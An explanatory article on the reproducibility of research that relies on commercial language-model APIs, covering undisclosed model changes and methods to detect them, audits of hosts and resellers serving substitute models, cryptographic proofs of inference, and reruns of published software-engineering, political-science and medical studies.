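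OpenAI mentions only that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, meaning servers reserved for them. They have to ask its sales team, and the deprecations page lists no price. This might be worthwhile for a company that has built a product on GPT-4o, but probably not for a researcher who wants to relabel a few thousand tweets.

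## Detecting undisclosed changes behind an API

Providers can change a model without announcing it or changing its name. A researcher who suspects this can't confirm it or rule it out by rerunning an old prompt once, because an unchanged model gave 80 different answers to the Feynman prompt at temperature 0. The researcher has to compare how often each answer appears before and after the suspected change.

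Suppose a model labelled a borderline tweet "relevant" 60 times out of 100 in March and 52 times out of 100 in June. An unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A useful test rarely raises a false alarm and has high power, which is the chance of detecting a real change.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the first well-known attempt to measure such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the task that drew the most attention, the models had to think step by step and then say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 did not reason step by step as instructed, and its average answer shrank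 from 638 characters to 4. It called almost every number composite, which gives a score of about 50% because half of the numbers were prime.

The first version of the paper tested primality on only 500 numbers, all prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI Snake Oil replied that the paper showed a change in behaviour but no loss of ability. Models acquire their abilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, whereas developers regularly adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". On a test made up entirely of primes, this change looks like a collapse in accuracy. Even when the March version listed the possible divisors, it did not carry out the divisions.

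The revised paper included composite numbers, and the March GPT-4 still scored 84%. The choice of numbers probably explains most of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and more than four-fifths of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could spot many of these, an ability that the June version did not show with the same prompt.

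Whether the ability survived matters little to someone repeating a study, because the original prompt would have given a different result in June either way. But the comparison was not a method for detecting undisclosed changes, since OpenAI had published the two snapshots as separate versions and the test needed many questions with known answers.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works on any prompts, including ones without a correct answer. The researcher collects completions from the API and from a reference. The reference can be the original weights, if the developer has published them, or completions that someone saved from the same API earlier. The similarity of two completions is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

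D = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the API sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples)

If both samples come from the same model, completions resemble each other as much across the samples as within them, and D is close to zero. Suppose that 50-token completions match at 12 positions on average within each sample but at only 9 between the samples. D is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the researcher runs a permutation test, shuffling all the completions into two random groups many times and recalculating D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the researcher concludes that the two sources differ.

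With 25 prompts and ten completions for each, the test had a median power of 77% against models that the team had quantized (compressed to a coarser number format) or watermarked (altered so that software can recognise their text). It also usually detected a model fine-tuned on code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at telling the FP16 version of a model from the FP32 version.

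In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced different output distributions from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the output distribution of its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, a co-author of the study, co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper the company learned of the work only on publication. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could alter the output.

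A failed test does not show how much a study's results would change. Larger distances were only moderately associated with larger differences in HumanEval accuracy (R² = 0.39).

### Logprob tracking

Logprobs contain far more information than the words a model happens to choose. Chauvin and colleagues use them to detect changes with requests that cost almost nothing:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for a single token of output with its logprobs. The API returns the logprobs of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
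2. Repeat this to collect the same number of responses in two periods, because the logprobs fluctuate with the server's rounding.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's logprob within each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens:

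   S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

   Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average logprobs of token *i* in the first and second periods.
6. Run a permutation test on S.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with three tokens, an update lowers the logit of "relevant" from 2.0 to 1.9 and raises that of "irrelevant" from 1.5 to 1.55. The logprobs move from −0.55, −1.05 and −2.55 to −0.62, −0.97 and −2.52, so S is about 0.06. Greedy decoding would still return "relevant" every time. Someone who could see only sampled words would need more than 3,000 answers from each period to detect that the share of "relevant" had fallen from 57% to 54%. Someone who could see the logprobs would detect the shift after a few responses, provided that it is larger than the fluctuations from rounding.

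To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered copies of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The costs are for sampling once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

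| Method | What it compares | AUC | Smallest deletion reliably detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.92 | 0.1% of weights, or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.88 | 6% of weights | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token completions of 25 prompts | 0.67 | 50% of weights | $146 |

Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. Its cost advantage over the algebra benchmark is much clearer than its AUC advantage, because the confidence intervals for AUC overlap. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model far less per step.

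### What four months of monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before, making roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons in total. A 5% significance level would have produced thousands of false alarms, so they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7. This rule would have missed the small update in the example above, and probably most single steps of fine-tuning too.

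Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose names users might expect to refer to fixed weights. The host Fireworks had nine suspected changes across 14 endpoints. The other three of the 37 affected closed models, including xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

None of the 37 was on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. This is some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise not to change snapshots, or at least made no large changes to them. It also suggests that many of the fingerprint changes that Ristea and Mavroudis recorded on OpenAI's models were harmless, although they collected their data in 2026.

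Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

Without the companies' records, researchers cannot confirm the 37 detected changes. Some may not have involved the weights. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause.

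Infrastructure faults can matter as much as a new model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Logprob tracking also depends on what the provider exposes. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned logprobs, and Anthropic's API returns none. A provider could recognise the prompt "x" and answer it from an unchanged copy of the model, or refuse requests for a single token. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began requiring at least 16 tokens of output through OpenRouter, though not through OpenAI's own API.

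### Tracking changes without logprobs

The 2026 paper's method, B3IT, works without logprobs. It relies on near-ties between possible output tokens, which rounding on the server can tip either way. A tiny change to the weights will usually break such a tie. B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples these prompts 50 times for a baseline, then repeats a few requests later. If a prompt that used to alternate between two answers now always gives the same one, the model has probably changed.

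On altered copies of open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while model equality testing reached 0.88 for $67. B3IT found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. A separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints detected lasting changes on eight.

One of these is independently confirmed. According to Together AI's public changelog, on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has a different number of parameters. The company had disclosed the change, but old scripts would have kept running, as with Google's redirects.

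B3IT needs a temperature at or near 0, so it can't test Anthropic's recent models, which reject that setting. It also benefits from the rounding differences that batch-invariant servers remove. If hosts adopted such servers, fewer prompts would presumably be suitable.

### When a host serves a different model

A host may also save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways of detecting this. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style could not tell an original model from a compressed copy, scoring about 50%, the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself was also unreliable, because models rarely gave their own size or number format correctly, and a hidden system prompt could often make one model identify itself as another.

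A host can make detection even harder by answering only some requests with the cheaper model, or by sending well-known benchmark questions to the genuine one.

Honest hosts complicate the matter too, because they use different default temperatures, system prompts and number formats. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each returned answer is to it:

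z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is its negative logprob at a given temperature. An honest host's unusual settings shift the z scores of all its answers together, so the auditor first chooses the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. After this adjustment, a substitute model still tends to produce individual answers with unusually high z scores. The test counts answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than a locally run copy of the genuine model would produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

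Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. When a host replaced 10% of answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests costing less than 16 cents. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When its developer's own platform served it and the answers were long, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it replaced 25% of answers. An auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so the method does not work for GPT or Claude.

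Which changes a test should detect depends on its purpose. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compared two ways of scoring the same sessions. A score based on the model's own token probabilities raised an alarm every time the temperature changed. A classifier raised one in at most 14% of sessions with harmless changes, such as a new temperature or an added system prompt. The more tolerant classifier suits a customer who suspects fraud. A researcher repeating a study would often want the stricter probability score, because a new system prompt can alter the results even if the model is genuine.

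### Audits of resellers

Some researchers reach closed models through resellers, often because the official service is expensive or unavailable in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) calls resellers "shadow APIs" if they bypass regional restrictions and do not disclose where they send requests. It identifies 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been peer reviewed.

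They then tested eight models at three of the services, making 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Two advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On test endpoints whose model the team knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. A 3% rate would produce about one false alarm among 24 endpoints with no substitutions. A match is still only probabilistic evidence, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat it as proof of which model ran or of an intent to deceive.

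An endpoint can pass the identity test and still give very different results. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, yet they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The three scores may have been so close because the services shared a supplier or setting, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A researcher who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through one of these services would have reported a result that nobody could reproduce on the official API.

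Two other audits found similar variation. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on answers from official APIs and applied them to ten commercial gateways. The classifiers labelled 97% of the official API's GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, with four gateways below 75%.

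In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on factual questions that the genuine models get right and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, the gap between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

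Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, and 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a flag. Passing once is therefore weak evidence about the next month's data. Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The extra tokens could come from a long hidden prompt, which might change the answers, or just from inflated accounting, and users cannot see which.

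### What proof would require

All of these tests give statistical evidence from outside, but proving that a particular model produced an answer requires the provider's cooperation. The provider would publish a commitment, a short code that it can compute only from one exact set of weights and that does not reveal them. With each answer, it would then supply a cryptographic proof that those weights produced that output from that input. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the weights secret, which a company with a closed model would presumably insist on.

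The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs of inference is computation time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zero-knowledge system zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof for Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's scheme needs only milliseconds for both steps, but its proofs are about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and include some of the model's weights and internal values.

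*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) keeps the weights hidden and produces a separate proof for each layer of the model, so that many machines can share the work. The auditor has to check every layer's proof for a full guarantee. NanoZK also replaces some of the model's operations with approximations that are easier to prove. These barely affected prediction quality in tests, but any change in the arithmetic can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so the provider would also have to generate its answers with the approximated model.

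Trusted hardware requires less computation than cryptographic proofs. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that can certify which software and data it has loaded. Cai and colleagues consider this approach more promising for large models, but providers would have to adopt the hardware, and users would have to trust its manufacturer.

With either approach, researchers need more than a commitment to the weights. The proof must also show the complete input that reached the model, including any hidden system prompt. The commitment must date from the original study, because one published today would identify only today's model. If Gilardi and colleagues had received a commitment with their labels in 2023, another researcher could now check whether an endpoint ran the same weights.

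## What happened when published studies were run again

A changed model does not necessarily change a study's findings, and a study can fail to reproduce for reasons unrelated to the model. To find out how often each happens, researchers have to run published studies again, as Angermeir and colleagues did for software engineering. They searched the 2024 proceedings of two leading conferences, the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and Automated Software Engineering (ASE). They collected 85 papers, made up of the 78 ICSE papers, out of about 425, that reported experiments with language models and seven ASE papers that had earned an ACM badge for sharing their materials.

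Of these 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that seemed complete, and the team managed to run only five of those. It partly reproduced two of the five and failed to reproduce the other three.

### How the team compared old and new results

Five researchers divided the 18 studies among themselves. For each study, one of them packaged the code in a container, a self-contained software environment that behaves the same way on different machines, and a co-author reviewed the changes. The researchers did not ask the original authors for help because they thought it might bias the rerun, though asking might have turned up some missing files.

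They ran each study 30 times, or until the cost reached $500. The limit affected only a study of code translation, which they stopped after 15 runs because each run cost about $30. The other four studies each cost between $30 and $40 for all 30 runs.

Angermeir and colleagues considered a published figure likely to be reproducible if it fell inside a 95% interval calculated with the Bayesian bootstrap. This method gives the observed results random weights, calculates the percentiles of the weighted results, and repeats this 10,000 times. The averages of the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

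| Study | Version of the OpenAI model | Runs | Published figures inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | Not given; rerun used gpt-4-0613 | 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Code summaries | Not given; rerun used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 30 | None |
| Writing search patterns (regular expressions) | June 2023 version of GPT-3.5; rerun used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 30 | 5 of 26 |
| Vulnerability detection | Not given; rerun used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 30 | About two-thirds |
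| Log parsing | Given | 30 | 25 of 32 |

### Three of the reruns in detail

The code translation study reported that 79.9% of GPT-4's translations from Python into other programming languages worked. In the rerun, the interval was 45.6% to 55.3%. For translations from Go, it reported 85.5%, and the rerun's interval was 50.1% to 54.5%. No single run exceeded 56% for either language. Sampling cannot plausibly explain gaps of around 30 points when the 15 runs differed from one another by far less.

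In the vulnerability study, GPT-3.5 looked for security flaws in C and C++ code. With one prompt, its precision, the share of the code it flagged that really was flawed, ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs, while its accuracy on all the code stayed between 50% and 54%. The model probably flagged few pieces of code in some runs, so a few changed answers could change the precision a lot. The published precision of 75.2% falls within the interval of 53% to 81%, but the interval is so wide that almost any figure a researcher might have reported would too. The original authors ran their experiments twice, too few times to reveal such a wide spread.

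Log parsing turns the messages that a computer system records into a structured form. The rerun covered two measures of the parser's quality on 16 datasets, giving 32 figures. It left out another of the original study's measures because the shared code did not calculate it. Angermeir and colleagues count 25 of the 32 figures inside their intervals, but the correct count may be 24, because their published examples include one further figure just outside its interval (0.968 against a lower limit of 0.971). The gaps were small for the figures outside their intervals. The largest gap they list is between a published 0.857 and a rerun value of 0.912, and the rerun did better than the original in the four clearest cases.

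These two partial successes show a weakness in the test, which is lenient towards noisy measurements and strict towards stable ones. One of the log parser's published figures, 0.881, failed against a rerun median of 0.900, while the vulnerability detector's published precision could have been 17 points below the rerun median and still passed.

Full reproduction was also a very demanding standard. Even if nothing had changed, about one published figure in 20 would fall outside a 95% interval by chance. With 32 independent figures, the chance of all of them falling inside would be only 19% (0.95^32). Chance would account for one or two of the log parser's seven misses, so something did change, but the change hardly matters to anyone deciding whether to use the parser.

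The other two reruns are more informative about whether the original conclusions hold. The study of code summaries originally found that adding automatically extracted information about the code to the prompt improved the summaries. In the rerun, this still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. In the study of regular expressions, most figures changed, but Angermeir and colleagues saw the same trends, such as better scores when the model had ten attempts instead of one. That trend is weak evidence, because a score that counts success in any of ten attempts can hardly be lower than a score based on one.

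### What five reruns can establish

If a published figure falls outside the interval, something other than sampling differed between the original study and the rerun. It could be the model, the reconstructed software or a mistake in the original work. Angermeir and colleagues could seldom tell which, because for four of the five studies they either did not run the model version used in the original or could not know whether they had.

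For the code translation study, they also had to rebuild the software that compiles and runs programs in five languages. A wrong compiler setting would have lowered the success rate just as a weaker model would. For the regular expression study, they had to reconstruct the missing evaluation code. They used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 in three reruns. It is newer than the version named in the regular expression paper and probably newer than those used in the other two, since papers for ICSE 2024 were due well before the conference.

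The log parsing study had specified its model version, and its figures matched best. This is consistent with the idea that naming the version helps, but one study is not enough to establish it. Log parsing may be a task on which models give stable answers. Angermeir and colleagues looked for features shared by the two partly reproducible studies, such as a badge or a comparison of several models, but found none.

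Five studies are too few to estimate how much of the field would reproduce. Even if a third of all such studies were fully reproducible, there would be a 13% chance that five chosen at random would all fail. These five were also not a random sample, since they were the ones with working code.

Angermeir and colleagues reject the idea that old results can serve as a lower bound on how well newer models perform, because code translation and some of the code summaries scored lower in the rerun. This is a fair reason not to assume steady progress, but the lower scores could partly come from the rebuilt software or from prompts that suited the earlier model better.

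### Broken code stopped more studies than retired models

The team recorded every fault it found in the 18 studies that had seemed ready to run. The table separates the 13 studies it could not run from the five it could. A study can appear in several rows.

| Fault | 13 studies that did not run | 5 studies that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scripts or other files | 6 | 0 |
| Unstated versions of software libraries | 4 | 2 |
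| Errors in the code | 4 | 1 |
| Retired model | 3 | 2 |
| Incomplete instructions | 3 | 1 |
| Code that would not execute | 2 | 0 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 1 | 1 |
| Withdrawn external service | 1 | 0 |

The list includes no retired model for ten of the 13 studies that did not run. Two had both a retired model and faulty code, and one failed only because outside services had disappeared. Some retired models may have gone unnoticed, because a script with missing files stops before it requests the model. Even so, ordinary software faults clearly stopped more studies than retired models did.

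The reporting in the full set of 85 papers was also poor:

- 35 papers shared no code or data, and another 15 shared too little to recover the study.
- 8 did not name the model, and used phrases such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT".
- 29 gave the temperature, and 14 gave other settings such as top-p.
- 22 explained how they dealt with the limit on the length of text a model can process.
- 50 gave their prompts or templates for them.

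Unstated model versions matter more than Angermeir and colleagues suggest when they conclude that retired models were the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. Ten of the 18 code packages did not specify a snapshot. A researcher can often work out which version of a library a study needs, as the team did for the code summaries, but may be unable to tell which snapshot of a closed model it used. Software faults explain most of the studies that did not run, but an unknown or changed model is one of the most likely causes when a study ran and gave different numbers.

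About a year after the conferences, roughly half of the packages with the ACM's "reusable" badge fell short of its requirements. The ACM awards this badge to code that reviewers have found complete, working and well documented. Of the eight packages that fell short, four were incomplete, three did not work and one had inadequate instructions. Angermeir and colleagues report 16 badged packages in total, but their own breakdown, 11 papers from ICSE and 4 from ASE, adds up to 15. Most packages had not changed since the conferences, so either the reviewers missed the faults or the libraries and services that the code relied on had changed.

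### Reruns without language models

Studies that don't use language models don't always reproduce either, so these failures are weaker evidence of a problem specific to language models. In *The reliability of replications* (2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce the numbers in one study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams with the original code got results with the same sign and on the same side of the significance threshold 95.7% of the time, but matched the figures to the second decimal place only 76.9% of the time. For teams with only a description of the method, the rates were 89.3% and 48.1%.

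The gap between reaching the same conclusion and getting the same numbers is wider when researchers reanalyse the data from scratch. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes a set of published studies that independent researchers had already reanalysed. The researchers reached the original conclusion in 83% of cases but recovered the effect size, within a narrow tolerance, in only 28%. A language model that wrote its own analyses did similarly well on the same studies, reaching the conclusion in 95% and recovering the effect size in 40%. By these standards, it is normal for a rerun to recover the conclusion but few of the exact numbers.

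### Labelling political texts

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) studied variation over time in political science, where researchers often use models to label texts. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) reports that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling had the same model repeat the same labelling tasks over several months. They also repeated one task many times and averaged the answers, and compared different models and versions. In each case the labels varied enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance.

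The team also had crowd-workers do the tasks repeatedly. The models' labels varied more from round to round than the crowd-workers' labels did, except for those of a Llama model that the team ran on its own computers, which varied less. Since the tasks were the same, this suggests that the variation came from how the models were run. But running a model locally avoids both undisclosed updates and the rounding differences that occur on a busy server, so the comparison does not show which of the two made the other models' labels vary more.

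Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison was uneven because it set several different models against a single pool of crowd-workers, which will naturally vary less. A fairer test would also vary the humans, for example by hiring three new research assistants each month. The objection weakens the general claim that humans are steadier than language models, but it does not affect the finding that one model's labels changed over a few months.

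More recent work suggests that newer models label individual texts reliably. For their 14 political science papers, Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and much more often than the 165 crowd-workers they recruited did. Clearer coding instructions reduced disagreement among the humans and among the more capable models, so some of the apparent unreliability comes from vague definitions.

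A finding can disappear even when labels agree well on average. *Benchmark Illusion* reanalysed a study of how economic news portrays Russian officials. The original study used crowd-workers' labels and found that news items were more likely to attribute good news than bad news to these officials. Eight models relabelled the items, and the paper repeated the analysis on each set of labels. The effect was again positive and significant with OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, but not with several others, and the estimate was negative with Google's Gemma-3-27B. Gemma and the larger OpenAI model disagreed on half of the items. Anyone can download these three models, so the differences between them are not due to a model being changed or retired. The original finding depends on who or what does the labelling, and the crowd-workers' labels are not necessarily correct.

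### A medical search study that two teams repeated

Systematic reviews in medicine try to find every study on a question, so specialists write long searches for databases such as PubMed, combining terms with AND, OR and NOT. In 2023, a widely cited study tested whether ChatGPT could write these searches. The study used the chat website because OpenAI had not yet released an API for ChatGPT, and it did not document settings such as the temperature.

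Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*. They inferred from the submission date that the original model must have been GPT-3.5, and ran each prompt with five to ten different seeds on several models. On one of the two datasets, their searches found far fewer of the relevant studies than the original had reported. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), who had run the original study, then repeated it themselves in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*. The table gives recall, the share of relevant studies that a search found. Both reruns used the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5.

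| Dataset and prompt | Human-written search | Original, 2023 | First rerun, 2024 | Second rerun, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF TAR, prompt with an example search | 84% | 50% | 14% | 51% |
| Seed collection, simple request | 72% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Seed collection, guided in four steps | 72% | 52% | 4% | 64% |

The second rerun used the same ChatGPT snapshot as the first but got 51% where the first had got 14%, so most of the difference must come from the procedure rather than from a change to ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to invalid searches. The original team had discarded badly formed searches and asked ChatGPT for new ones, but Staudinger and colleagues ran what the models produced, and 1,771 of their 11,200 searches had misplaced brackets. A search that the database cannot process finds nothing, which lowers the average. In the second rerun, software checked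 each search and asked again, up to 20 times, until a search returned between one and a million documents.

The guided prompt builds a search from an example of a relevant study. The original team reported results for whichever example worked best, while Staudinger and colleagues chose one at random. Wang and colleagues reproduced the published result by using the original example, but someone preparing a real review would not know in advance which example works best. Staudinger and colleagues' lower figure may be closer to what such a person would get, although it also reflects GPT-3.5's failure to produce a search in about 45% of guided cases.

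These differences were hard to avoid because the original paper came with no code and did not say how often the team had replaced badly formed searches. Staudinger and colleagues also had the models return their searches in JSON, a structured format that ChatGPT's website did not offer in early 2023. Wang and colleagues tested this change and found no significant effect.

Both reruns supported the main conclusion that searches written by the models miss too many relevant studies to replace a specialist's. The second rerun also confirmed that asking a model to refine an existing search makes the results more precise but loses some relevant studies. Wang and colleagues had an interest in defending their own work, but anyone can check their explanation by counting the searches that return nothing.

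### The same medical questions asked again later

Some researchers have repeated their own work after a delay. *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data* used GPT-3.5 to extract details such as tumour stage from clinical notes. The team ran the task in early April 2023 and again in mid-May, using the same dated model snapshot, notes and prompt, with the temperature set to 0. The two sets of answers matched 91.3% of the time, and the researchers judged the model stable.

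That may be good enough for averages across many patients, but in a database of individual patients about one entry in 11 would have changed within six weeks.

Chatbots have changed their answers more often. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put 12 clinical scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Google's Gemini changed its answer in seven of them, Microsoft's Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers followed the medical guidelines more closely and others less closely, with no consistent improvement. The companies had updated their chatbots in the meantime, but random sampling could also have changed some answers. The tasks and delays differ too much for a direct comparison with the clinical notes, though products without a fixed version would be expected to change more.

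### Reruns on a different model

Some reruns deliberately use a new model to test whether a finding holds more widely. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested published claims that particular ways of wording a prompt improve a model's answers. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff found almost no statistically significant differences and blamed weak methods in the earlier research. If they are right, the original results would have been unreliable even if every model had remained available.

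Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, set out only to update an earlier study of implicature, the meaning that speakers convey without stating it, by applying its method to newer models. They got different results, and looking for the reason led them to question the quality of the data and the definition of the task. They would not have raised these questions if they had assumed that the new models simply behaved differently.

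A finding that fails to replicate on a different model may still be correct for the original one. In 2026, Lindsey published evidence that some of Anthropic's Claude models can detect changes to their own internal processing. The experiment inserted the numerical pattern for a concept into the model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed anything. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed attempt to find the same ability in a large open-weight model, and tentatively attributes the ability to the way Anthropic trains Claude. This result limits how general the finding is but leaves open whether it is true of Claude. Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment because it requires access to Claude's internal processing, which Anthropic's API does not provide.

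## Which scientific conclusions closed models can support

A study's conclusion can hold up even if the closed model it relied on has since changed or disappeared, depending largely on what the researcher claims. Michaelov and colleagues sort claims into six types and ask whether closed models and open-weight models can support each type.

### Three obstacles

In their account, closed models create three obstacles. Two runs under the same model name may use different versions of the model (the versioning problem). Outsiders can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the language model or from another part of the system, such as a hidden system prompt (the credit assignment problem). And the provider withholds data many experiments need, especially the probabilities of words the model did not output (the information restriction problem).

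Michaelov and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a test of whether a model's output fits the physical world. In their example, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with something else. Most models would probably complete the sentence with "clothes". The researcher wants to know whether the model gives "leaves", which is unusual but possible, a higher probability than "water", which is impossible.

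With an open-weight model, the researcher can read both probabilities from a single run. If they are 0.1% for "leaves" and 0.001% for "water", then "leaves" is 100 times as likely. A researcher who can only collect answers from an API would see "leaves" about 10 times in 10,000 answers and would most likely never see "water", so could not estimate the ratio. Logprobs would probably not help, because the APIs that return them do so for at most 20 tokens.

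Asking a model which ending is more plausible is a different test from comparing the probabilities it assigns to each ending. Michaelov and colleagues make this point about grammar, where asking models to judge sentences favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned ones. Closed models are often both, so they could look better on this test than they would if their probabilities were compared directly. Providers could release these probabilities. The original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early closed model, gave probabilities for words the user chose, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has done so since.

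### Six types of claim

Closed models can most easily support the claim that something can happen at all, which Michaelov and colleagues call an existence proof. If a chatbot invents a court case, one saved conversation shows that it can, whichever component caused the error. Once the company retires the model, though, readers have to trust the saved conversation.

A closed model is also sufficient for generating solutions that someone can verify, such as the regular expressions in one of the studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran. Researchers can test whether a regular expression finds the right strings in a set of test cases, regardless of who or what wrote it.

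A model evaluation measures how a model behaves, on the assumption that it will behave similarly next time. For example, the code translation study that Angermeir and colleagues reran reported that 79.9% of GPT-4's translations from Python worked. Michaelov and colleagues think closed models can support such claims "only in principle", because the versioning problem has to be solved first. The translation study did not name a model version, and success rates in the rerun were around 50%.

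Comparing two language models requires separating each model's contribution to performance from that of the system around it. A chatbot that can call a calculator may beat another at arithmetic even if its language model is no better.

Some researchers go further and use a model's behaviour to explain what it has learned, as in the pillow experiment. A closed model could support such an explanation only if all three obstacles were overcome. An open-weight model is sufficient for this kind of explanation and for the four types of claim above.

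The sixth type of conclusion concerns what happens inside a model, such as whether Claude can detect changes to its own processing, which Lindsey tested. Michaelov and colleagues say closed models cannot support such conclusions. This is true for outsiders, but Lindsey could run the experiment at Anthropic, so a company can make discoveries about its own models that nobody else can check. Open weights are not always enough, because tracing a behaviour back to the training data also requires the data.

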